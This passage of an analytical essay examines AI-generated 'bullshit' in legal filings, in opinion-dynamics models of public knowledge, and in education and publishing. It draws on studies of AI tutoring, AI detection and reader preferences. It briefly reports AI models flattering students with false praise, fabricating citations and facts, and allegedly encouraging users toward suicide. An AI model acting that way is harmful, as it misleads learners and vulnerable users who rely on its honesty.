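Other people don't realise how much there is to check. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. Someone who types a question into a search engine may not think of the answer as AI text. Products made for lawyers also hallucinate, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%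 in leading legal research tools.

When several lawyers work on a brief, it can also be unclear who should check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

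The checking formula suggests a less innocent explanation. Suppose one citation in a hundred is fake, a check catches 90% of the fakes, and each fake costs the lawyer the median sum of $3,000. Checking a citation is worth up to $27 to the lawyer. If courts notice only one fake in five, it is worth up to $5.40, which buys very little of a lawyer's time. A lawyer who thought only about fines might therefore skip the check, even though the harm to the client and the court is just as great. The risk to a lawyer's licence and reputation is probably a better incentive than the fine.

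The known cases may also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to find. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the others. Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Hicks adds that AI can produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a search of court records won't reveal.

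Even so, courts are better placed than most readers to catch mistakes, because opposing lawyers have every reason to look for them and a judge rules on them in public. There may be nobody with the same incentive to look for invented references in a research paper.

### How many bullshitters a community can bear

A fake citation harms an identifiable client, opponent and judge. Frankfurt also worried that a society could gradually lose its knowledge of the truths it depends on, a harm that no single text causes. Olsson (2008), in *Knowledge, Truth, and Bullshit*, finds a puzzle in this worry. Frankfurt thinks that a society can prosper only if its members know a great many truths, and that massive amounts of bullshit would keep them from knowing these truths. Yet our society prospers, even though he thinks it is full of bullshit.

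Frankfurt suggested that we get by because we can tell when people are misleading us, but he also admitted that we are rather easily fooled. Olsson considers other answers. A well-informed minority with access to power may be enough, or most bullshit may occur where it does little damage. His most interesting answer uses a mathematical model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, in which a community can find the truth even if none of its members can recognise bullshit.

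Everyone in the model has an opinion about some quantity, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In each round, people see everyone's opinions and disregard any that are too far from their own. The greatest distance they will tolerate is their confidence level, ε. They then revise their opinions by the rule

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = αᵢ*T* + (1 − αᵢ) *f*ᵢ(*x*(*t*)).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, *T* is the truth, and *f*ᵢ is the average of all opinions within ε of person *i*'s, including their own. The number αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the truth attracts person *i*, perhaps through measurements or good reasoning. Anyone with an α above 0 is a truth-seeker.

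Olsson treats a person whose α is 0 as a kind of bullshitter, because nothing connects that person's opinion directly to the facts. The person need not intend to mislead anyone. A social bullshitter still averages the opinions of people with similar views. An asocial bullshitter also has a confidence level of 0, so their opinion never moves from its arbitrary starting point.

Suppose that 70% of the houses in a town would flood in a severe storm. Ann is a surveyor with an α of 0.2, and her first estimate is 50%. Ben has an α of 0 and starts at 40%. Both consider opinions within 20 percentage points of their own. The average of their opinions is 45%, so Ann's next estimate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50%, and Ben's is 45%. A round later they are at 52% and 47.5%. If they continue, both approach 70%, even though Ben never looks at a flood map, because he takes Ann's opinion into account.

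Other people can prevent this, depending on what they say. The table shows where Ann and Ben end up when they also hear from people who never change their minds.

| Other voices | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One person who always says 10% | 70% | 70% |
| One person who always says 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Ten people who always say 40% | 46% | 41% |

The most extreme claim does no harm because it is too far from what Ann and Ben already think, but the more moderate error permanently keeps both of them from reaching the truth.

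Olsson doesn't give a maximum number of bullshitters, and the mathematics suggests that there is no general maximum. In one of Hegselmann and Krause's simulations, half the people were slightly attracted to the truth and the rest were social bullshitters, yet the whole community reached a consensus fairly close to the truth. In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, Hegselmann and Krause (2006) also prove that under certain conditions a single truth-seeker can lead everyone to the truth. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that, under mild assumptions, all the truth-seekers converge on the truth even if others aren't attracted to it.

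The bullshitters themselves are less likely to reach the truth. If it lies near one end of the scale, those who start far away may form a separate group and stay there. The same can happen when the truth-seekers get better at finding the truth, because they move towards it so fast that they no longer influence the others. A higher confidence level helps, since people then listen to a wider range of opinions.

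The prospects are worse if some people won't listen at all. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, added "campaigners", who all repeat one false opinion and never revise it. In one set of simulations, 50 truth-seekers tried to find a value of 0.1. The sum of their squared errors over 50 rounds averaged 15.8 without campaigners and 21.5 when 25 campaigners repeated 0.3. It stayed close to 15.8 when the campaigners repeated 0.5 or 0.7.

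Douven and Hegselmann also added "free riders", who behave exactly like Olsson's social bullshitters. Free riders can pass on the influence of campaigners whom the truth-seekers would otherwise ignore. In some settings, all the truth-seekers found the truth when campaigners were the only other participants, but none did once ten free riders joined. Increasing the free riders from ten to fifty made little difference to whether the truth-seekers succeeded, although it could leave them further from the truth. The number of bullshitters a community can tolerate therefore depends on whether the bullshitters listen to others and on who else takes part.

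### What cheap text changes

Olsson admits that the model is unrealistic. In it, everyone sees everyone else's opinion, and people average these opinions, which makes sense only for quantities. The model also assumes that people report what they believe, but a typical bullshitter may know better than he says. The model is even less realistic when AI text is easy to produce.

The model gives each person one voice, but someone with a language model can publish the same claim under hundreds of names. The last row of the table shows the effect of ten such voices, which draw Ben almost completely away from Ann. They affect Ann less, and no number of them could bring her below 46%, because the facts keep pulling her up.

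A published page also stays the same, whatever others say, until someone edits it. A false page therefore behaves like an asocial bullshitter, and Olsson's reassuring results are mainly about social ones. If many pages repeat the same error, they behave like campaigners, even if nobody is running a campaign.

The greatest danger is a fall in α. Suppose Ann stops surveying houses and instead asks a chatbot, which answers from other people's estimates. Her α falls to 0, like Ben's, and neither of them has any connection to the houses. This could happen even if the number of false texts doesn't increase. But a system that retrieves the actual flood map could raise Ben's α above 0. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs, as the experiment on conspiracy theories showed. Whether AI text brings a community closer to the truth depends largely on whether it replaces people's contact with the facts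 or provides contact to people who had none.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect. People in the model judge an opinion only by how close it is to their own, while real readers also consider its source, and institutions can remove or label what is false. For example, the judge in *Mata* attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling as a warning, and the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported the full text with working links to other fake cases. Within days of a librarian noticing and writing to his contacts there, both databases had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Three years later, UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and that court was also warning about fake cases.

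That was one document, in a profession with paid editors and librarians who repeatedly check the page at night. Probably nobody would check every travel blog that closely.

### Machines in public debate

In *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, the philosopher Rachel Robison-Greene (2025) attributes the damage to public life to the kind of speaker a chatbot is. The paper starts from Frankfurt's theory of what makes someone a person. A woman who is avoiding sugar may want a slice of cake and also want not to act on that desire. If the second desire guides what she does, she is acting as a person. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a being that follows its desires without caring which of them move it. Robison-Greene calls chatbots and other online bots "virtual wantons".

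Robison-Greene's argument about public debate assumes that reasons for acting depend on what an agent cares about, or would care about if fully informed, and that AI doesn't care about anything. Robison-Greene infers that AI can't act for reasons, and concludes that machines can give us only bullshit about what we ought to do.

This doesn't follow, because a reason can be good whoever supplies it. Suppose a bot comments on a council's online consultation that a new road would send floodwater into a school. Residents care about the children, so they can check the claim and weigh it even though the bot doesn't care.

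Robison-Greene is more convincing about what happens after someone speaks. People in a debate can be ashamed of a bad argument, change their minds or answer for what they said. If bots post most of the comments, residents may spend their time replying to claims that nobody believes or will take back. That would be a loss even if many of the comments were true.

The evidence in the paper is thin. Robison-Greene cites a health survey in which 52% of people who had started a new wellness trend in the past year had found it on social media, and only 37% of participants regarded their doctor as their most trusted source of medical information. These figures aren't about AI, and they don't show that the trends were harmful. The paper also cites reports of chatbots that encouraged users to kill themselves, one of them an allegation in a lawsuit. Such cases are far more serious than anything in a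 comment section, but they involve private conversations. Bullshit may now be more common than ever, as the paper claims, but it includes no measurement of this. The persuasion experiments are better evidence that chatbots can affect public opinion, though they reveal little about how large numbers of bots affect debate among people.

### Text that becomes more alike

Text can also do collective harm without being false. Language models tend to produce wording that many people have already used. If millions of people ask a few models for help, each may get a better text than they would have written alone, but the texts become more alike.

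There is some evidence that AI can make work more generic. Researchers at Cornell University asked Indian and American participants to write about topics such as their favourite food or festival, and gave some of them a ChatGPT-based tool that suggested how to continue. They found signs that the tool made the writing more uniform. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems, left to run repeatedly by themselves, produced generic work. This happened without any retraining, whereas some critics had feared that models would become bland by training on other models' output.

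The Cornell experiment deserves more weight because people were doing the writing, which is closer to ordinary use. The second study was largely about images, as its title suggests, and people seldom leave a system to run on its own output. Neither study shows how much variety has disappeared from what people read, or how much they would miss it. Readers don't need much variety in flood-risk reports, but they lose more when an essay about a family festival leaves out the details a model is unlikely to produce, since those may be the reason to read it.

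Uniformity also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose a traveller compares two lists of hot springs, each with one entry in ten wrong. If different people researched the lists independently, both will have the same entry wrong only about once in a hundred. If one model wrote both and makes the same mistakes each time, both will have the same entry wrong one time in ten, and the traveller will trust the error more because the lists agree. By contrast, when a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, anyone comparing the answers could see that they contradicted one another.

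## Assessing uses in education

Most teachers think something has gone wrong when a student hands in a language model's work, even if every sentence in it is true. The questions about harm don't explain this objection, because a student essay's only reader is usually a teacher who knows the subject, can spot most of the mistakes and won't act on anything it claims. By that test, an essay on medieval history is about as harmless as the designer's eighty words about the weather.

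Suppose a lecturer asks thirty first-year students to write 1,500 words on whether the Black Death ended serfdom in England. She sets the essay to give them practice in historical reasoning and to see how well they do it. Nobody needs the essays themselves, since historians have already written better ones.

Suppose a student is writing an essay about how the plague affected serfdom. He first argues that it killed so many people that labour became scarce, and peasants could bargain for their freedom. Then he reads that labour also became scarce in parts of eastern Europe, where lords tied peasants more tightly to the land. He has to work out why similar shortages had opposite effects, and he may have to discard his first page. The lecturer set the essay so that he would do this reasoning. A language model can write a paragraph about eastern Europe in seconds, but a student who hands it in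 has skipped the reasoning, however good the paragraph may be.

### Whether "bullshit" names the fault

Suppose Leah has a model write her essay. She checks every claim against the reading list, corrects two dates and tells the lecturer what she did. It is hard to call this bullshit in any sense, because the essay is true, she cares that it is true, and she hides nothing. But she hasn't practised building an argument, and the lecturer still doesn't know whether she can build one.

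Tom writes his own essay and bluffs about a book he hasn't opened. Parts of the essay are bullshit by Frankfurt's strictest standard, but writing it gives him some practice and lets the lecturer see how he reasons with little information.

A bullshit essay can therefore still serve part of its purpose, and avoiding bullshit doesn't guarantee that an essay will. If the lecturer wanted Leah to write the essay herself, she was wrong to let something else do the exercise, whether or not the essay was bullshit. A reader who commented on Routledge's article in Times Higher Education compared university to a gym. People drive when they are in a hurry, but we still encourage them to run, and we hold races in which driving would be cheating.

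Writing is especially hard to delegate without losing the benefit of the exercise. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, point out that we often discover what we think by looking for the right words. Someone who already has a thought can tell whether a model's sentence captures it, but a student who has only ever prompted a model may not know what she wanted to say, so she can't tell whether the model has expressed her opinion or given her one. This argument is convincing for the essay on serfdom, but less so for a lab report with a fixed format, where the student did most of the thinking in the lab.

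Hicks, Humphries and Slater were right to apply the word "bullshit" to a student who passes off an essay he hasn't read as his own work. But a teacher who objects only to bullshit has no grounds for complaint against Leah.

### Four uses

Students and teachers use language models for more than writing essays, and the answers to the practical questions differ for each use.

| Use | Who checks the truth | What the student must still do | What would count as failure |
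|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assessed work | The student, then the marker | Whatever the task is meant to exercise, which in an essay usually includes choosing the words | The student can't explain or defend the work |
| Explaining and tutoring | The people who set up the tutor, since a beginner rarely can | Try each problem before seeing the answer, and later solve similar ones alone | The student does well with the tool and badly without it, or learns something false |
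| Giving feedback | A teacher, for anything that affects a grade | Decide which comments are right, and make the changes | The student follows bad advice, or nobody has read the work |
| Preparing teaching material | The teacher, before the class sees it | All the exercises | One mistake reaches the whole class, or checking takes longer than writing would have |

### Writing assessed work

Markers are poor at noticing AI text. In a 2024 study, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers for 33 invented students across five psychology modules to markers who didn't know about the test. Routledge reports that 94% of the work went undetected, and that it earned grades about half a classification higher than the average student's, or about five marks out of a hundred on the usual British scale. The researchers used GPT-4, and markers now face much better models.

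*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course in which students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm, although the rules supposedly banned AI. After the professor announced that the final would be in person and supervised, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%.

The comparison is imperfect, because a final may be harder than a midterm and students at home have more time. But the students who left were probably not the most confident ones, so their departure should have raised the average. A fall of 47 points suggests that a lot of students had help, but it isn't enough to tell how many.

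Software that detects AI text can't settle the matter either. Its flags become less reliable as fewer students hand in AI-written essays. Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 40 students in a year group of 200 hand in AI-written essays, the detector flags 24 of them and one or two honest students. About 94% of its flags are correct, though it misses 16 essays. If only four students hand in AI-written essays, it flags two or three of them and about two honest students, so only about 55% of its flags are correct.

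Benito Cao, who teaches politics at the University of Adelaide, relies mainly on asking students to declare how they used AI. In 2023 he had ChatGPT write a profile of him. It got his country of birth and his employer right and nearly everything else wrong, although an accurate profile was the first result of a web search. In *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It*, Cao (2025) concludes that ChatGPT is the "master bullshit artist" of our time because it writes about anything with the confidence of an expert.

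Cao nevertheless lets his students use it. He builds his policy on four principles:

- caution, which means warning students that a model can be wrong and teaching them to verify what it writes;
- trust, which means giving them clear rules and the reasons for them;
- relevance, which means matching the rules to what employers will expect; and
- transparency, which means having students say how they used the tool.

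Cao's students may use a model to get ideas and improve their expression, but the essay must be their own work and they must understand all of it. If they use a model, they add an appendix that explains how, with a list of prompts where relevant. He tells them that leaving out the appendix is equivalent to stating that they didn't use a model. He also advises them to keep their notes and drafts in case he needs to ask about them.

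The rule about the appendix is clever because it turns a student's silence into a claim that he worked alone. If that claim is false, he has lied, and he can't tell himself that he never made it.

Cao tried this in two runs of a course with 214 students, who submitted 199 essays. The table gives the share of each essay that the detection software Turnitin flagged as likely to be AI-generated.

| Share of text flagged | Essays | What Cao found |
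|---|---|---|
| 0% | 155 | No concern, including some essays with declared use |
| 1–20% | 28 | Within the range where false alarms are more likely |
| 21–60% | 12 | No problematic use after a closer look |
| Over 60% | 4 | Problematic use in all four |

Two of the four students had used ChatGPT to cut corners during health, work or family troubles, and their essays were poor. The other two had put their text through tools such as Grammarly so often that it sounded robotic, and they didn't think they had done anything wrong.

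Cao concludes that his approach can minimise misconduct. But his figures would look much the same if many students had used a model skilfully and not disclosed it, which the Reading test suggests is easy. He also had no comparison group. The better evidence is that half the marks came from seminars and a test that students did in person. When Cao examined the 12 essays with middling scores, he found their quality matched how those students did in the course overall.

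Declaring the use of AI prevents deception, but a student can still miss out on practice, as Leah did when she declared everything and skipped the exercise. Cao guards against this by requiring that the essay be the student's own, but he allows help with "expression", and Sparrow and Flenady would say that finding the expression is much of the thinking. A sensible rule would depend on the student. Someone who grew up speaking Polish loses little practice in history if a model corrects the articles in her essay, but she loses a great deal if it turns three vague notes into a paragraph.

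### Explaining and tutoring

Students who ask a model for an explanation are usually poorly placed to check it. Universities often tell students to take responsibility for whatever they get from a model. *Cut the bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025) calls this perverse because it makes beginners answer for the accuracy of claims that they came to university to learn how to judge.

Flenady and Sparrow connect the problem with Plato, whom defenders of AI often cite as having been wrong about writing. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words reach people who can't understand them, and that the words can't defend themselves when their author is absent. They think universities address this worry by attaching a named author to each text, who can answer for it, and by training readers to assess what they read. A chatbot's explanation has no such author, and first-year students don't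 yet have the training to assess it.

This is a good argument against leaving a beginner alone with a general chatbot, but it doesn't rule out a tutor that somebody else has checked. The incurious Mrs Smith could teach evolution because her school had prepared the notes. A lecturer can likewise give worked solutions to a model and instruct it to keep to them. The lecturer is then responsible for the content, as she would be for a textbook she had assigned.

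Two well-known trials tested tutors of this kind. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some students had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints based on teachers' advice and withheld the answers. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only books, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On a later exam taken without any help, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used only books, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as the books-only group.

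The practice scores were a poor guide to learning. The hints removed most of the harm, but the tutor's very large advantage in practice had disappeared by the exam. A student can copy a correct answer without learning anything from it, so the accuracy of the answers wasn't the main problem here.

The result was much better in a Harvard trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each of 194 physics students took one lesson in a class with plenty of group work and another at home with an AI tutor, with the formats swapped for half of them. The researchers based the tutor's instructions on good teaching practice and included step-by-step solutions. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in slightly less time. But the trial covered only two lessons, tested students soon afterwards, and took place at a university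 whose students are unusually good at studying alone.

Other research doesn't give one clear answer. In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 papers that could test cause and effect. These made up about 3% of the 1,686 papers in the collection the review drew on, as of the end of June. Five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools, whereas the March edition had found none there.

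In that March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reported the same pattern as the Turkish trial. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had the tool, but results were mixed once they worked alone. Tools that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of answers looked more promising than general chatbots. The evidence in the November review is less clear on this point. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, reports that general chatbots sometimes do as well as products made for education, and that most AI tools don't help students learn. The most useful ones help students understand and practise.

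Deming, an economist who began as a sceptic, is more hopeful. He read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. He worried that researchers might have left disappointing results unpublished, so he looked separately at the 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine of these (64%) were positive, compared with 65% of all 75 studies.

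That is reassuring but weak evidence, because with 14 studies the true share could plausibly be from about 35% to 87%. Counting positive studies also gives an afternoon's experiment the same weight as a year in a school, and it mixes tests that students took with the tool and tests they took without it. Summaries in this field warrant caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combine many earlier studies. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

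Deming and the Stanford researchers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that a model can help students who do their own thinking but hurt those who leave it to the model. Langreo (2026) adds in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that a human tutor's level of involvement appears to be a key factor.

### The case against AI teachers

Better trials would not satisfy Sparrow and Flenady, who argue that a model's output is bullshit and, strictly speaking, meaningless, because a machine can't act on what it seems to assert. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a small child announces that the house is on fire and then starts playing with her teddy bear. She doesn't know what she is saying, because anyone who understood those words would try to get out of the house.

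This part of their case shows less than they hope, because they accept that a model's output may be reliable and that reliable output can justify a belief the way wet umbrellas justify believing it is raining. Reliable output is all a student needs to learn when the Black Death reached England.

Their other arguments don't depend on the word "bullshit":

- Learning facts depends on skills, such as reading a difficult text or answering an objection. Students acquire these by watching people who have them, practising, and getting criticism from someone who once struggled with the same things.
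- A good teacher shows students what it is like to care about a subject. They see that someone they admire minds whether a date is right.
- Students learn to take their own opinions seriously because other people do. If a machine writes the lessons and marks the essays, nobody does.
- Universities won't go on paying people for work that a machine does more cheaply, so an AI "assistant" will tend to replace the teachers it was supposed to assist.

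All of these objections would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Sparrow and Flenady themselves say that even perfect content couldn't provide the example a teacher sets. The prediction about jobs is the most speculative, because what universities pay for depends partly on what students and governments demand.

They also consider the objection that books have no teacher in them either. They answer that a book has an author who chose its words and vouches for them, whereas a model's designers may never see what it writes. This difference is real, but a university that tests an AI tutor and puts its name on it takes on some of the author's role.

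A harder objection to answer is that many people have no good teacher for AI to replace. Sparrow and Flenady admit that most Australian universities stopped offering long discussions in small groups years ago, if they ever did. They leave open whether to offer poor students an inferior education when the alternative is none, and suggest free textbooks and correspondence courses instead. Deming mentions a randomised trial in Sierra Leone in which students who used Google's Guided Learning tool made huge gains in maths compared with students who had their usual lessons. A maths test can't measure the value of a teacher's example. But whether an AI tutor is inferior depends on what the student would have had without it, and for these students it seems to have been an improvement.

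### Feedback and grading

Feedback on a draft is among the safer uses, if the student wrote the draft. Leah could write her own essay and then ask a model which paragraph is weakest. She would have done the exercise and would know her argument well enough to reject a silly comment. Sparrow and Flenady themselves say that language models are surprisingly good at suggesting improvements to writing.

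The main danger is flattery. If a model calls a student's confused paragraph "nuanced," the student has no reason to rewrite it, and he is the person least likely to notice that the praise is false. A useful test is to give the model a paragraph with a known fault and see whether the model finds it.

Grading is different because a grade affects what happens to the student, and other people rely on it. The usual safeguard is for a teacher to check the model's marks. Sparrow and Flenady think teachers won't keep this up because of automation bias. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right gradually stop checking it. A lecturer who has agreed with the first sixty grades will probably not read the sixty-first essay closely, though the university will still hold her responsible for the grade.

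The argument is sound but incomplete, because institutions can address the problem. Airports face a similar one with staff who look at X-ray images of harmless luggage all day, so they insert pictures of fake weapons. A university could add a few essays with deliberately wrong grades to each batch and count how many the markers catch. If they catch few, nobody is really checking. Even a perfect check on the grades wouldn't answer the complaint that no person has thought about what the student wrote.

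A model can also give feedback to the teacher. Fesler and colleagues report that automated feedback to human tutors can improve their teaching and their students' results, particularly when the tutors are inexperienced or have low ratings. This avoids much of the difficulty, because the tutor can judge the advice and the student still has a human tutor.

### Preparing teaching material

The simplest case is a teacher who plans lessons with a model. The teacher knows the subject and can check a worksheet before anyone sees it, and one check catches errors for the whole class. Fesler and colleagues found that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time planning without lowering the quality of the lessons.

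Sparrow and Flenady warn that teachers who design classes with AI will struggle to explain why students shouldn't write essays with it. But the explanation is fairly easy. Students are meant to learn by writing their essays, whereas a teacher writes a worksheet for pupils to learn from, and it works equally well whoever wrote it. For the same reason, trainee teachers should be careful about using AI, since a trainee who never plans a lesson herself may not learn how.

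A more awkward problem is that pupils may mind their teachers using AI. Meltzer reports that knowing a teacher used AI can affect students' motivation, and the advice in her headline is not to tell them. That is bad advice if it means hiding the use of AI from anyone who asks. Teachers needn't label every AI-generated quiz, just as they don't announce which textbook an exercise came from. But a school that requires students to declare their use of AI can hardly let teachers deny theirs. Handwritten comments on pupils' work may be a better way to show that somebody cares.

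Using AI can also end up saving no labour. Sparrow and Flenady recall that online course platforms were supposed to save labour but created a surprising amount of it. A teacher who has to check forty generated questions to find ten good ones might as well have written ten herself.

### Whether the label helps

Hicks hoped that calling ChatGPT's output bullshit would put students off using it. Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024) reported his view that students who come to class unprepared may find it easier to trust an expensive and much-hyped computer than themselves, though they "probably understand things better than they think". He had recently seen many more C and D marks in the first two years, most likely because of AI.

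This is kind and often true, and a student who believed it might write her own essay. But the warning works only while AI essays are poor. The AI essays in the Reading test did better than the average student's, and students can see how much models have improved. Routledge cites a survey in which 88% of undergraduates said in 2025 that they had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. The label didn't stop these students, though the survey can't show how many would have used AI without the label.

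The warning also gives students the wrong reason, because it wouldn't apply to an essay like Leah's.

Routledge objects that the label makes good teaching harder because it encourages two mistaken responses to AI. He calls their supporters prohibitionists and diversionists, and contrasts them with critical inclusionists.

Prohibitionists would ban AI in assessed work and enforce the ban with detection software, declarations and interviews. Routledge thinks the ban will fail, because companies are building AI into everyday software and students are learning to disguise their use of it. One student described making the flawless AI text "a bit shitter". Routledge expects the ban to catch only the students who know least about AI.

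Diversionists set work for which using AI is impractical. They may look for tasks that a model can't yet do well, but such tasks soon go out of date. Or they may return to supervised exams, which Routledge considers a step backwards because exams can be narrow, encourage rote learning and make students anxious.

Critical inclusionists bring AI into their teaching. They show students how it works and how to question what it writes, and they use it for reading lists, study plans, role plays and debates. Some also argue that students would rather not do the work they are paying to learn from because universities set too many impersonal, high-stakes assignments with a single attempt, in large courses where nobody knows the students' names.

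Routledge would replace the general insult "bullshit" with words for particular faults. He suggests "botsplaining" for a confident explanation with no basis, and "botlicking" for flattery. These words are more useful in a classroom because students can check whether an answer contains either fault.

He also says there is a clear consensus for critical inclusion in the literature on teaching. Some of that literature supports him. *Beyond the ban*, for example, argues that universities can neither ban nor ignore AI, and should redesign their assessments around learning instead of surveillance. But other scholars disagree. Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, argue that adopting language models turns academics and students from creators of knowledge into "epistemic consumers", and gives technology companies control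 over knowledge. Sparrow and Flenady want AI use to be taught only in separate study-skills units. AACE's *Assessment in Times of GenAI* divides the field into four camps, one of which wants restrictions based on age or knowledge, and notes that few studies have systematically compared institutions' responses.

There seems to be broad agreement on a weaker claim, that a total ban on AI in higher education is neither possible nor desirable. Even Flenady and Sparrow say this. It doesn't follow that AI belongs in ordinary teaching. If few people have compared the policies, a consensus about which is best would rest largely on opinion.

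Cao's teaching counts against Routledge's complaint about the label "bullshit". He tells his students that ChatGPT is a bullshit artist, puts up the warning "Caution – Bullshit Ahead", and then lets them use it. He also requires declarations and interviews students when he has doubts, which Routledge lists among the prohibitionists' methods. So a teacher can use the word without banning the tool, and can borrow from more than one camp. Hicks's hope and Routledge's fear about the label are both still guesses. One could test whether it puts students off learning to use AI well by giving two classes the same lesson, one with the label and one without.

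### One assignment under three policies

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. One reasonable argument for being stricter with younger children is that they are still learning to write, so they have the most to lose if AI writes for them. But a rule against all student use also excludes carefully designed AI tutors, and schools can't enforce it at home. Deming argues that unenforceable bans are unfair because honest students fall behind those who ignore them.

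The essay on serfdom shows why the choice matters. Besides Leah and Tom, the class includes Marek, who argues well but writes awkward English.

**Under a ban**, the students write at home without AI, and the lecturer runs the essays through a detector. Leah obeys and spends her afternoon working on eastern Europe. Tom runs out of time, has a model write the essay, makes the prose less polished and gets a better mark than she does. Marek writes every argument himself, then puts his text through a grammar checker several times without knowing that it uses AI, and the detector flags him. The policy gives Leah good practice, but the lecturer can't rely on any of the three marks.

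In a supervised exam, the students write by hand for two hours. The lecturer can now trust that the work is theirs, and it is obvious that Tom has read little. But Marek is slow, and anyone who thinks of eastern Europe after an hour has no time to start again. The exam shows what students can do under pressure but gives them much less practice in changing their minds. The lecturer could restore some of that practice by announcing the question three weeks in advance.

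Under **declared use with a conversation**, students write at home. They may ask a model to find sources, raise objections and correct their grammar, but not to write paragraphs, and they append an account of how they used it. Each then talks to the lecturer for ten minutes. Leah asks a model to attack her draft, and it raises the objection that scarce labour bound peasants in eastern Europe. She has lost the chance to find the objection herself, but she still has to read about it and answer it. Marek declares his grammar checker, which the rules allow. Tom hands in an essay written by a model, without an appendix. When the lecturer asks him why scarce labour freed peasants in one place and bound them in another, he can't say, although his essay explains it.

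With thirty students, the lecturer should choose the declaration and the conversation. Shy students may do badly in conversation, so she should ask about the essay without expecting polished answers. The conversations would take five hours in total. With three hundred students they would take fifty hours, and a university that won't pay for that would do better to base the grade on a supervised exam and set the essay as ungraded practice. Tom might still have a model write the essay, but he would gain no marks by doing so.

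## Assessing uses in publishing

People who buy a book or a newspaper care about what they can rely on it for, and that is very different for a novel, a news report, a guide to wild mushrooms and a scientific paper. They don't usually care whether writing it benefited the author, whereas students are supposed to gain something by writing their essays.

### Fiction and poetry

Readers know that a novel's characters don't exist, so it rarely matters whether whoever wrote it cared about the truth. It does matter for a memoir, which is presented as fact, and for a historical novel, which may leave readers with firm beliefs about, say, the Black Death.

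A poem can be bullshit in another way, because Easwaran's theory covers aims and attitudes as well as truth. He imagines a designer who commissions poems for handbags in a language the designer can't read. The poet writes the first few in earnest, then realises what they are for and starts writing lines that only have to look like poetry. Easwaran also thinks a poem about loss would be bullshit if the poet never considered whether he felt any. By that standard, any poem about loss by a language model seems to be bullshit, but we can't judge from that whether the poem is any good.

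Readers can judge that without knowing who wrote a text, and several experiments have asked them to. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most detailed one. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, and three AI models from 2024 did the same. The writers and 516 general readers then chose between paired passages, one by a person and one by a model. In another version, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

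Other tests were simpler. *Bot or not* gave each participant one of six short stories, three of them by ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a test in which the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess who wrote them. Lawrence (2025) says the human contributors, including Robin Hobb and himself, have sold around 15 million books between them.

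| Test | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, models with instructions and examples only | 28 trained writers | Strong preference for the human passages, by odds of almost eight to one on quality |
| The same passages | 516 general readers | Modest preference for the AI passages on quality |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned model | Both groups | AI passage chosen on quality about 58% of the time by the writers and 70% by general readers |
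| The same fine-tuned passages, judged on likeness to the author's style | Both groups | AI passage chosen about 74% of the time by the writers and 80% by general readers |
| *Bot or not* | 1,682 adults | Higher ratings for the AI stories |
| Lawrence | Visitors to his blog | Higher ratings for the AI stories |

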